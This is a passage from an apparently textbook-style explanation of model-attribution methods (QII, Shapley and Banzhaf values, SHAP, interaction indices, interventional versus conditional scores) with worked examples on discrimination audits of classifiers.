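Removing gender from the inputs barely changed the mutual information, and in two cases increased it. A measure of the disparity between men and women changed more, but in no consistent direction. It rose from 0.033 to 0.096 for the support vector machine on the arrests data, but fell from 0.223 to 0.129 for the random forest. An observer could not reliably tell from any of these measures whether the model had received gender as an input.

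The zeros in the last column are true by definition, since replacing a value that isn't an input to the model can't change its output. They aren't experimental evidence for QII. The other QII values are more informative. On the adult data, mutual information is nearly the same for all four models given gender as an input, but the influence of gender is more than three times as large in the support vector machine as in the random forest.

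The association measures still correctly show whether men and women receive different results, whereas influence shows whether the model uses gender as an input. Withholding gender from the model left its decisions almost as closely associated with gender as before, because other inputs carried much of the same information.

Random draws also make the influence of gender look smaller than the effect of switching it. About two thirds of the people in the adult data are men, so a random draw returns a person's own gender 56% of the time. The logistic regression's influence of 0.036 therefore implies that switching gender would change about 8% of decisions, if we weight men and women equally. This understatement is greater when one value is rare. If 99% of people share a value, the influence for any of them is at most 0.01, even if changing the value would always reverse the decision.

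Gender's measured influence is also zero when a model receives gender but ignores it. Datta and colleagues consider it a policy question whether supplying gender is discriminatory in that case, and note that supplying it might indicate an intention to discriminate.

### Proxies and the gap between groups

A proxy is an input that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for race. The QII paper finds which inputs produce a gap between groups by randomising each input in turn and measuring the gap again. The effect of randomising is clear, but the paper is inconsistent about the sign of the result. By its definition, an input whose real values widen the gap has a positive influence, but its charts and discussion give such inputs a negative one.

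In the income model, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by 0.09, while randomising sex narrowed it by 0.07. Randomising relationship, which records a person's role in the household, widened the gap by 0.09. In the arrests model, randomising race narrowed the gap between racial groups by only 0.01, but randomising drug history widened it by 0.08 and randomising smoking history widened it by 0.05. Real drug histories therefore offset part of the gap that the other inputs produced. Removing drug history because it correlates with race could widen the gap.

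An input's influence on decisions overall is a poor guide to its effect on the gap. Drug history had the most influence on the arrests model's decisions, and relationship had the third most on the income model's, but using the real values of either input narrowed the gap.

The paper concludes that a classifier would be fairer if it didn't use the inputs that widen the gap. This holds for the trained model when those inputs are replaced with random values, but a model retrained without them could rely on related inputs instead. For example, in the paper's own comparison, training the random forest on the adult data without gender reduced the disparity measure only from 0.315 to 0.302.

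It also treats any input with a high influence on the gap as a proxy. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but an input can produce a gap without correlating with the protected characteristic by itself. For example, each applicant's file might contain two codes, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that always differ for men and always match for women. Neither code alone correlates with gender. A model that hires people whose codes differ hires every man and no woman, and randomising either code removes the gap.

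Whether it is wrong to use a proxy depends on the purpose and on one's view of fairness. Datta and colleagues give the example of SAT scores, which American universities widely accept in admissions even though the scores may be proxies for several protected characteristics. Some universities have made the scores optional for this reason. QII can measure how much the scores affect decisions, but not whether that effect is acceptable.

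### Simulated discrimination by ZIP code

The researchers introduced discrimination of a known size to test whether QII responds to it. They randomly assigned ZIP codes to the people in the adult data and made a fraction f of the codes discriminatory, meaning that anyone in the protected group with one of those codes automatically received a negative decision. As f rose, the influence of gender on decisions increased almost linearly, while the influence of marital status, initially the highest, declined. They ran the same kind of test for race on the arrests data.

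The straight line is what the definition predicts. Because the codes are random, each person has a chance f of living in a discriminatory area. If gender is pivotal with average chance g₁ in those areas and g₀ elsewhere, its overall influence is

(1 − f) × g₀ + f × g₁,

which rises steadily with f when g₁ is larger than g₀. Marital status loses influence because a woman in a discriminatory area receives a refusal whether or not she is married.

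The test confirms that QII can detect a rule that uses gender directly. It doesn't reproduce the harder case of redlining, where lenders avoid neighbourhoods in which a particular racial group lives. The ZIP codes in the test are random, so they can't serve as a proxy for gender. In real redlining, a model may take ZIP code as an input but not race. The influence of race would then be zero, and an auditor would have to measure the influence of ZIP code on the racial gap.

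### What "causal" means here

The QII paper calls its measures causal because they change an input and observe the result, whereas a correlation only describes values that occur together. The measured effect is on the model's output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this explicit by separating a person's true characteristics from the values entered into the algorithm. An intervention changes the entered income but not the person's real income. The entered values cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the real characteristics. Janzing and colleagues credit the QII paper with this idea.

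*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) also describes a classifier as a causal model with only two levels. The inputs form the first level and the output forms the second, and no input affects another.

In an example from *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024), raising the ice cream sales figure changes a model's prediction of drownings, although selling more ice cream does not cause drownings. *Null importance* (2026) accordingly treats causal relevance as separate from association and predictive usefulness. An input has no causal relevance if setting it to any value would leave the distribution of the real outcome unchanged.

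Some researchers want explanations to account for how real characteristics are related. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) considers a television presenter who reads out a weather model's forecast. If a black box receives both forecasts but uses only the presenter's, unary QII assigns all the influence to the presenter's forecast. This correctly describes the black box, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know where the forecasting skill comes from.

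*CAFÉ* (2025) is a method for testing whether a model has stopped using an input that its developers tried to remove. It measures both direct and total influence, using a diagram of which inputs affect which others. Changing the target input alone gives its direct influence, and also updating the inputs that depend on it gives its total influence. At the moving company, gender has no direct influence. But if gender accounts for the whole difference in lifting ability in the diagram, changing "female" to "male" also raises a woman's lifting score, and the approval rate for women rises from 20% to 60%. The analyst can't get the diagram from the model, so the total influence is only as reliable as the analyst's explanation of why men and women in the data lift different weights.

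## The influence of sets of inputs and its division by the Shapley value

Unary QII does not measure influence that inputs have only in combination, as in the two-input example at a = b = 0. Datta and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a classifier that approves only people who are both old and rich. If a young, poor applicant is refused, changing only the age or only the income does not change the decision. Neither input therefore has any influence by itself, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal.

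Such cases were common in the adult data. Datta and colleagues evaluated 19,537 people, and for more than half of them each input alone had zero influence on the decision, so a report based on unary QII would show them only zeros.

### Set QII and marginal QII

The remedy is to replace several inputs at once. For a set S of inputs, set QII is

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋S U_S),

where U_S stands for random values of the inputs in S. These values all come from the same randomly drawn person, so they keep their usual relation to one another but lose any relation to the inputs outside S.

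Suppose 40% of people are old, 25% are rich and 15% are both. For the young, poor applicant, the influence of age and income together on approval is 0 − 0.15 = −0.15. If we took the age from one person and the income from another, the influence would be −0.10, because 40% of 25% is 10%.

Marginal QII measures what one input adds to a set that we are already replacing:

ι(i, S) = ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S).

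For the young, poor applicant, replacing income adds nothing if we do it first, but adds −0.15 if we have already replaced age. For an old, rich applicant, whom the model approves, replacing income first has an influence of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Replacing it after age adds only 0.25, because many of the random ages have already led to a refusal.

An input therefore has one marginal influence for each set of other inputs it can be added to. In the adult data, which has 13 inputs, each input has 4,096 marginal influences, and a usable report has to combine them into one number.

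### The Shapley value

Datta and colleagues combine influences with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which gives the amount each group of players can earn. The Shapley value divides the joint earnings of all the players among them. In QII, the players are inputs and v(S) is the set influence ι(S).

Imagine the n inputs entering a room one at a time. Each receives the amount that its arrival adds to v, and its Shapley value is the average of this amount over all n! orders of arrival:

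φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all orders,

where P is the set of inputs that arrive before i in a given order.

Many orders give the same set P, so we can add them up by sets instead. A set S comes immediately before i in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! orders, since its members can arrive in any order and so can the inputs after i. This gives

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i.

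With 13 inputs there are about 6.2 billion orders but only 8,192 sets. The weights are the same as if we first chose the size of S at random, from 0 to n − 1, and then chose a random set of that size.

For the two-input example at a = b = 1, let a and b again be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The set influences are 1/2 for a, 2/3 for b and 5/6 for both. There are two orders:

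| Order of replacement | Added by a | Added by b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| b, then a | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values of 1/3 and 1/2 add up to 5/6, the influence of both inputs together, whereas the unary influences added up to 7/6. Expected gradients, with baselines drawn from the same distribution, gave 11/36 and 19/36, close to the Shapley values of 12/36 and 18/36.

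If we instead replace the inputs with a fixed baseline of zero, all three set influences are 1. Both Shapley values are then 1/2, as they were when we averaged over the two paths that raise one input at a time from that baseline.

At a = b = 0, with random replacements, the single influences are zero and the joint influence is 0 − 1/6. The Shapley value divides this equally, so each input gets −1/12. It is therefore nonzero where unary QII is zero, but it doesn't show that the two inputs have to change together to affect the output.

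### Axioms for the division

Game theorists justify the Shapley value by properties that a fair division should have. Datta and colleagues discuss five:

- **Symmetry.** If i and j add the same amount to every set that contains neither, they get equal shares.
- **Dummy.** An input that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to v(N), the influence of all the inputs together. This is completeness under its older name.
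- **Additivity.** If we add two value functions, each input's share in the sum is the sum of its two shares.
- **Monotonicity.** If i adds at least as much to every set under one value function as under another, its share under the first is at least as large.

Because of efficiency, when the quantity of interest is the chance that the decision changes, the shares add up to the proportion of people who get a different decision from the person in question. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants, the shares add up to 0.10 for a refused applicant and 0.90 for an approved one. An income score of 0.05 is therefore half of the total for the refused applicant, but only a small part of it for the approved one.

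In 1953 Shapley proved that his value is the only one with the first four properties. A standard proof starts with games in which a set is worth 1 if it contains every member of some group T and 0 otherwise. The members of T are interchangeable and everyone else is a dummy, so each member must get 1/|T|. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, and additivity lets us add up the shares.

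In the two-input example, the weights are 1/2 for the group {a}, 2/3 for {b} and −1/3 for {a, b}, because the two single influences add up to 1/3 more than the joint influence. Splitting the −1/3 equally gives 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 for a and 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2 for b. The Shapley value always splits a joint effect equally among the inputs involved, which is why it gave 2 points each to the short credit history and the heavy credit use in Shanklin and colleagues' example.

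Datta and colleagues argue that additivity makes little intuitive sense for influence, because multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant would require multiplying every influence by it too. This objection is weak, because efficiency already requires the influences' total to grow by the same factor. For example, changing from fractions to percentage points multiplies everything by 100.

A better reason to doubt additivity is that the sum of two value functions may not describe any model. If two lenders average their scores and compare the result with a cutoff, a set's influence on the new decision is generally not the average of its influences on the two original decisions. Additivity is useful, however, for scores without a cutoff. If a forest averages the scores of many trees, each input's share for the forest is the average of its shares for the trees.

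Datta and colleagues avoid assuming additivity by relying on Young's 1985 theorem that the Shapley value is the only division with symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity. They illustrate monotonicity with a person who receives reports on two loan applications. If gender had a consistently higher effect in one application, gender's score should be higher in that report. This condition covers every set of inputs, so the axiom doesn't apply if gender matters more in that application when combined with some inputs but less when combined with others.

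Symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity together imply the dummy property. In a game where every set is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give every input a share of zero. A dummy adds nothing to any set in its own game, just as in the zero game, so by monotonicity its share must also be zero. The three axioms also imply additivity, because only the Shapley value satisfies them and it is additive. Young's theorem therefore justifies the Shapley value in a different way, but anyone who thinks additivity is wrong for influence still has to reject it.

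### The Banzhaf index

The main alternative, the Banzhaf index, gives every set equal weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i.

We can think of the Banzhaf index as tossing a coin for each input other than i to decide whether to replace it, then measuring what replacing i adds on average. With two inputs, the index equals the Shapley value, but with more inputs the two can differ considerably. With 13 inputs, the effect of replacing i alone has a weight of 1/13 in the Shapley value and 1/4,096 in the Banzhaf index. Sets of four to eight other inputs have about 85% of the weight in the Banzhaf index and 38% in the Shapley value. Datta and colleagues therefore consider the Banzhaf index more suitable if the significant effects come from large sets, and the Shapley value more suitable if they might also come from small sets.

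The Banzhaf index does not satisfy efficiency. Suppose that a decision depends on three inputs and changes only if we replace all three. Each input changes the decision when added to only one of the four sets of other inputs, so each gets 1/4 and the total is 3/4. If replacing any two is enough, each gets 1/2 and the total is 3/2. The Shapley value gives each input 1/3 in both cases.

The Banzhaf index satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency, which means that if we merge two inputs into one, the merged input's influence is the sum of the two separate ones. This matters when a data set records the same fact twice. The adult data, for example, contain education both as a level, such as "11th", and as a number. In the case where all three inputs must change, suppose two of them are the records of education and the third is income. The Shapley value gives education 2/3 in total and income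 1/3, but gives each 1/2 if we delete the duplicate, so education gets more credit merely because it is recorded twice. The Banzhaf index gives education 1/2 either way, though income's influence rises from 1/4 to 1/2 when we delete the duplicate.

### From Štrumbelj and Kononenko to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used cooperative game theory to explain individual classifications in 2010, six years before QII. An earlier technique, Shapley regression values, retrained a linear model on every subset of the inputs to see what each input added. It measured how useful an input is for training, and it required training thousands of models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2014 method keeps the trained model, replaces the left-out inputs with values from the training data, and averages the model's output over those values.

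Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe QII's calculation as nearly identical to this method and independently proposed, within a framework that covers more than attribution. Their own method, SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), belongs to what they call additive feature attribution methods. These explain a prediction with a simple sum,

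g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. They show that six existing methods have this form, including LIME, DeepLIFT and QII, and they ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: with every input present, the sum equals f(x).
- Missingness: an absent input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its attribution does not fall.

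Only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency, and consistency corresponds to monotonicity, so this is essentially Young's theorem applied to predictions. Missingness is needed only to fit the game-theoretic result to this class of methods.

SHAP's value function is the model's expected output given the inputs that are present:

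w(S) = E[f(z) | z_S = x_S].

For the two-input example, w is 1/6 when we know neither input, 1/3 when we know a = 1, 1/2 when we know b = 1, and 1 when we know both. Learning a first adds 1/6 and learning it after b adds 1/2, so its average is 1/3. Learning b first adds 1/3 and learning it after a adds 2/3, so its average is 1/2. QII gave the same shares by averaging the same numbers, but in the opposite order.

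This is no coincidence. QII starts with all the real values and replaces them, while SHAP starts with none and introduces them. Suppose that SHAP draws the absent inputs independently of the ones it keeps, as QII does. Then the set influence of S on one person's score is

v(S) = f(x) − w(N \ S),

where N \ S is the set of inputs outside S. What i adds to S when we replace it is therefore

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = w(N \ S) − w(N \ (S ∪ {i})).

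The right-hand side is what i adds in SHAP when it is introduced after every other input outside S. So i contributes the same amount in any order of replacement in QII as in the reverse order of introduction in SHAP. Reversing all the orders gives the same set of orders, so the averages over them are equal.

Lundberg and Lee treat independent draws as an approximation justified when the inputs are independent. When the inputs are correlated, their conditional expectation generally gives different scores from QII's draws, because the two methods define an absent input differently.

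The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function, so it does not settle such questions. For the same prediction, random replacements give Shapley values of (1/3, 1/2), while a baseline of zero gives (1/2, 1/2). Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in this family of methods.

For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP score of an input is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The model has no joint effects to divide, so the order in which inputs are introduced does not change their scores.

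### Mr X and two others

Datta and colleagues used Shapley values to write reports for three people whose classifications looked surprising. The first, Mr X, comes from the adult data. He was 23, had never married, had left school in the 11th grade and worked in craft and repair. The model, a forest of decision trees, placed him in the low-income class even though he had made $14,344 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. His race was recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander and his country as Vietnam, and they suggest he might suspect that one of these was the reason.

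According to his report, the inputs that counted most against him were marital status, relationship (his role in the household, recorded as "own child") and education. Capital gain counted most in his favour. Race and country ranked in between.

Unary QII could not have shown that the capital gains helped. When the model already puts someone in the low-income class, replacing one input can only keep that result or reverse it, so no single input can have a positive influence. An input can get a positive score only after we replace other inputs. For example, if we gave Mr X a random person's marital status and education, the model might classify him as high-income because of his capital gains, and replacing the gains would then lower his chances.

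His scores also have to add up to minus the proportion of people whom the model places in the high-income class. The negative scores must therefore outweigh whatever the capital gains contribute in his favour.

The report answers Mr X's question about the model reasonably well, but it gives him little guidance on what to change. Marital status and household role overlap heavily, and the score for each is an average over many combinations, so he can't tell from the scores whether changing one of them would be enough.

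The second person, Mr Y, had even higher capital gains, of $41,310, but only a preschool education, and he worked in fishing. The model also predicted a low income for him, mainly because of his occupation. Datta and colleagues remark that his low education did not seem very important to the model's prediction. However, education appears twice in his chart, once as a level, which is near the favourable end, and once as a number of years, which ranks second among the inputs that counted against him. To judge education as a whole, one would have to replace both inputs together and compute their set influence.

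In the arrests data, the model predicted a history of arrests for Mr Z, who had no record of drug use or smoking. His report attributed this mostly to his race (Black), his year of birth and his gender. This is strong evidence that the model used race directly, since an input the model doesn't use gets a Shapley value of zero, just as it gets a score of zero in unary QII.

### Scores for pairs and larger sets

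The Shapley value gives the young, poor applicant −0.075 for age and −0.075 for income. A model that counted age and income separately could produce the same scores, but then changing either one would help. To tell the two models apart, we need a score for the pair itself.

The usual starting point is the amount by which the joint effect of i and j differs from the sum of their separate effects, when we have already included the set T:

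Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

For the young, poor applicant this is −0.15 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −0.15, so the entire influence belongs to the pair. The result would be zero for a model that counted the two inputs separately.

In the two-input example at a = b = 1, set QII gives 5/6 − 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/3. The pair score is negative because replacing the second input reduces the product by less once the first has been replaced. SHAP's value function gives 1 − 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/6 = +1/3, because learning that both inputs are high raises the expected score by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The two methods give the same Shapley values but pair scores of opposite sign. A report that calls two inputs "complementary" or "redundant" must therefore specify whether the score measures the effect of replacing inputs or introducing them.

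All the common indices agree on the pair when there are only two inputs, because T must then be empty. With three or more inputs, they average over the sets T in different ways. Grabisch and Roubens (1999) defined two of these indices, the Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf interaction index. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) added a third, and *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) proposed two more.

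To compare them, suppose that each of three inputs adds 1 to the value by itself and that all three together add another 12. A single input is then worth 1, a pair 2 and the full set 15. If we allow scores for single inputs and pairs only, each index has to deal with the three-way effect of 12 in its own way:

| Index | Score of each input | Score of each pair | Sum of all six | What it preserves |
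|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 5 | 6 | 33 | Single inputs keep their Shapley values |
| Banzhaf interaction | 4 | 6 | 30 | Single inputs keep their Banzhaf values |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 4 | 15 | The total, and each input's effect by itself |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 6 | 15 | The total, and the closest fit to the other sets |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −2 | 6 | 12 | The closest fit with all sets weighted equally |

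All five satisfy versions of linearity, symmetry and the dummy property.

The first two indices define the score of a pair i and j recursively, as i's score when j is always present minus its score when j is always absent. In the example, one input's Shapley value is 7 when another is always present and 1 when it is always absent, so the pair gets 6. These indices don't satisfy efficiency once pairs are included. In the two-input example, the Shapley values alone add up to the required 5/6, so adding the pair's −1/3 gives the wrong total.

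Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this makes the scores hard to interpret. For a majority rule among three inputs, where any two are enough, the Shapley interaction index gives a score of 0 to every pair and −2 to the set of all three. As the number of inputs increases, the sum of the scores over all sets alternates in sign and its magnitude grows without limit, although the value being explained is always 1.

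Their Shapley-Taylor index restores efficiency. The score of a single input is its effect by itself, v({i}) − v(∅). The score of a pair is the average of Δᵢⱼ over all orders of the inputs, where T is the set of inputs that come before both. Another axiom, interaction distribution, keeps higher-order effects out of the scores for single inputs, so they are included in the scores for pairs. This is why the three pairs in the table share the 12 equally.

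*Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP* (2022) shows that an input's Shapley value is its single score under the index plus half the scores of all pairs that include it. In the two-input example with random replacements, a's Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 × (−1/3) = 1/3.

Tsai and colleagues object that the scores for single inputs ignore everything an input does in combination with other inputs. They imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.2 through poor cooperation. The full group produces 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, and a person alone also produces nothing. The Shapley-Taylor index gives every person and every pair zero, although a group of five produces 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191. Adding these scores gives a prediction of 2.84 for a group of five.

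Faith-Shap obtains these numbers by regression. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear fit to v(S) over all sets that is exact on the empty and full sets. Tsai and colleagues add a coefficient for every pair and use the same weights. They prove that theirs is the only index from such a fit that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Faith-Banzhaf weights all sets equally and does not satisfy efficiency. In the table's example, its fit also includes a constant of 1.5.

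The fit also has a drawback. In the table, Faith-Shap gives each input −1, although each adds 1 by itself. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for the same kind of result. If we subtract half the score of each of an input's pairs from its Shapley value, we also get 5 − 6 = −1. The Faith-Shap scores predict −1 for one input and 4 for two, both off by 2. The Shapley-Taylor scores correctly predict 1 for one input but predict 6 for two, which is off by 4. The Shapley-Taylor index therefore suits someone who wants to know what an input does alone, and Faith-Shap suits someone who wants a short summary of how the model responds to all the combinations.

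All these indices depend on the choice of value function. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that, if absent inputs are drawn independently, the Shapley-Taylor index gives zero to inputs that the model does not use. It may give them a nonzero value if absent inputs are drawn conditionally on the rest.

Language offers many examples of interaction, since the effect of a word often depends on its neighbours. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the Shapley-Taylor index to a network that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", an interaction that captured the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in the score. Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap on BERT, trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the words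 "Never" and "forgot" each counted against a positive rating, but their interaction was strongly positive, at 0.82. Without a score for the pair, that positive effect would have to be divided between two words that are each negative by themselves.

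## What it means to remove an input when inputs are correlated

Real inputs are usually correlated, so Shapley scores depend on whether we choose replacements for the absent inputs to fit the inputs we keep. For example, people with high incomes tend to have larger savings. To remove savings from a loan application, we could reasonably replace it with values drawn from all applicants or only from applicants with similar incomes, and the two methods can give different scores for the same prediction.

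### Three value functions

Let x be the input under explanation, S the set of inputs we keep, and x_S their values. Most methods define the value of S, written w(S), in one of three ways:

- With a fixed baseline, the absent inputs take their values from one reference input x′, so w(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).
- With independent draws, they take the values of a randomly drawn person, whatever the kept values are, so w(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
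- With conditional draws, they take the values of a randomly drawn person who shares the kept values, so w(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose we keep an applicant's income of $200,000 and remove the savings. Independent draws will sometimes pair this income with savings of a few hundred dollars. Conditional draws use only the savings of people who earn $200,000.

Researchers call scores from independent draws interventional, marginal or off-manifold. They call scores from conditional draws observational, on-manifold or conditional. QII scores are interventional. SHAP scores can be either kind, because SHAP's definition uses conditional draws and its usual approximation uses independent ones.

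The two-input example f(a, b) = a × b² shows how far the definitions can differ. Let a be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, let b always equal a, and explain the score of 1 at a = b = 1:

| | Baseline of zero | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with neither kept | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Value with a kept | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value with b kept | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Value with both kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
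| Shapley value of a | 1/2 | 7/24 | 3/8 |
| Shapley value of b | 1/2 | 11/24 | 3/8 |

With neither input kept, the average score is the average of a³, which is 1/4. If we keep a = 1 and draw b independently, the average score is the average of b², which is 1/3, so a adds 1/12 when we introduce it first. Still with independent draws, a adds 1/2 when we introduce it after b, and the average of the two is 7/24. If we instead draw b conditionally on a = 1, then b must also be 1 and the score is 1.

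If we add a third input c that copies a and that the model ignores, c gets an interventional score of zero and the other interventional scores don't change. The conditional scores of a, b and c are each 1/4, because knowing any one of these inputs is enough to determine the model's output. The conditional scores of a and b therefore each fall from 3/8 to 1/4, although the model hasn't changed.

### The case for interventional scores

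Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should show what the model responds to. Setting one entry of the model's input does not change the joint distribution of the other entries, and drawing those entries independently of it preserves that distribution. On this view, SHAP should have been defined by the independent draws it uses as an approximation, and better estimates of the conditional distribution would make its scores worse.

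In their example, the model returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two inputs are always both 0 or both 1. At (1, 1), the score exceeds its average by 1/2. With conditional draws, x₂ gets half of this difference, 1/4, even though the model ignores x₂. This is consistent with the Shapley value's dummy property, which concerns the value function rather than the model. Learning x₂ raises the expected score, so x₂ is not a dummy in the game.

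*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) therefore asks for a stronger property, that an input that never changes the model's output gets zero. It also shows that conditional scores are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose we estimate the conditional average from applicants who exactly match this applicant on the known inputs, and each of this applicant's values is unique in the data. Then knowing any single input leaves only this applicant, and the average equals the model's output for them. All the inputs therefore get equal shares, whatever the model does.

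Only the Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfies Sundararajan and Najmi's axioms, and one of their examples counts against both kinds of random draw. In the example, a model adds two independent inputs, each equal to 1 or 2. If 90% of people have a 2 for the first input and 10% have a 2 for the second, a person with two 2s gets a score of 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, although the model treats the inputs identically. With a baseline of (1, 1), each input gets a score of 1. Janzing and colleagues reply that unequal scores make sense here because the rarer value contributes more to the difference from the average. Their reply is convincing if the goal is to explain what sets the person apart from others.

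Janzing and colleagues also tested both kinds of score on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They defined the correct score as an input's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is the interventional score of a linear model. The interventional scores were closer to this standard than the conditional scores were. The tests show how far conditional scores can depart from the interventional definition, but not which definition is better.

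The main weakness of interventional scores is that they depend on combinations of inputs that may never occur. In the two-input example, computing them requires the model's output at points such as a = 1, b = 0.3. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) gives the examples of a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic and a birth date after graduation. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional scores, notes that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance.

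### The case for conditional scores

If b always equals a, the models a × b², a² × b and a³ give the same score for every case that can occur. Interventional scores still differ between them, assigning 7/24 to a in the first model, 11/24 in the second and the full 3/4 in the third. Conditional scores assign 3/8 each to a and b in all three. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this consistency an advantage of conditional scores, because a model's algebraic form can be misleading when different forms behave identically on real data. *InstaSHAP* (2025) makes a similar criticism of both fixed baselines and independent draws.

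A developer can exploit the difference between interventional and conditional scores to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The overall interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores for the two versions remained similar. The zero may accurately describe how the model uses recorded sex, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the further training had changed how the model treats men and women.

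They also tested a case where the correct explanation was known. Each of 20 inputs was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the cases, the outliers, the first five inputs were noisy readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier would give the five largest scores to the first five inputs. Interventional scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. Conditional scores failed far less often.

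The errors arose because independent draws can combine readings of a 0 with readings of a 1, which creates new outliers. This is good evidence that impossible combinations can distort a ranking. But the researchers had generated the data themselves, so they could draw from the exact conditional distributions. In practice, these distributions are usually unknown and have to be approximated, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

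Frye and colleagues propose doing this by training either a generative model to fill in the absent inputs or a model to predict w(S) directly. In both cases, the explanation depends on a second model, and readers can mistake its errors for properties of the model being explained.

Conditional scores can also point in the wrong direction for someone deciding what to change. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death, adds 40 percentage points if a patient's disease is severe, and subtracts 5 for intensive treatment. Half of all patients have severe disease. Intensive treatment goes to 90% of them and to 10% of the others. For a severely ill patient who receives it, the predicted risk is 45%, compared with an average of 27.5%:

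| | Severity | Intensive treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional score | +20 points | −2.5 points | +17.5 points |
| Conditional score | +11 points | +6.5 points | +17.5 points |

The conditional score for treatment is positive because treated patients are usually sicker. The score correctly describes what we learn from hearing that a patient is in intensive treatment. But a doctor who read it as the effect of treatment in the model would get the sign wrong.

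### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the application. Interventional scores suit questions about a particular model, and conditional scores suit questions about the world the data describe.

A linear model shows how correlation moves credit between inputs. Suppose the score is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all three inputs equal 1 in the case being explained. The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, their conditional scores are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

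The effect also appeared in a model of five-year mortality fitted to data on 25,535 Americans. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When the researchers included body mass index in the conditional explanation, it received credit and the other inputs' scores shrank. They suggest this could help an auditor detect a model that relies indirectly on an excluded characteristic, though simpler correlation analysis can also do this.

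To test the scores as explanations of the model, the researchers used loans from LendingClub, a lending site. They ranked each applicant's inputs by score, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the model is linear on the log-odds scale and an input's interventional score is exactly the change that setting it to its average would make. The test confirms that the score measures how the model's prediction responds to changed inputs, but it doesn't show that an applicant could make those changes.

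For a question about the world, they used gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one input from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores, because they also gave credit to genes that the model did not use.

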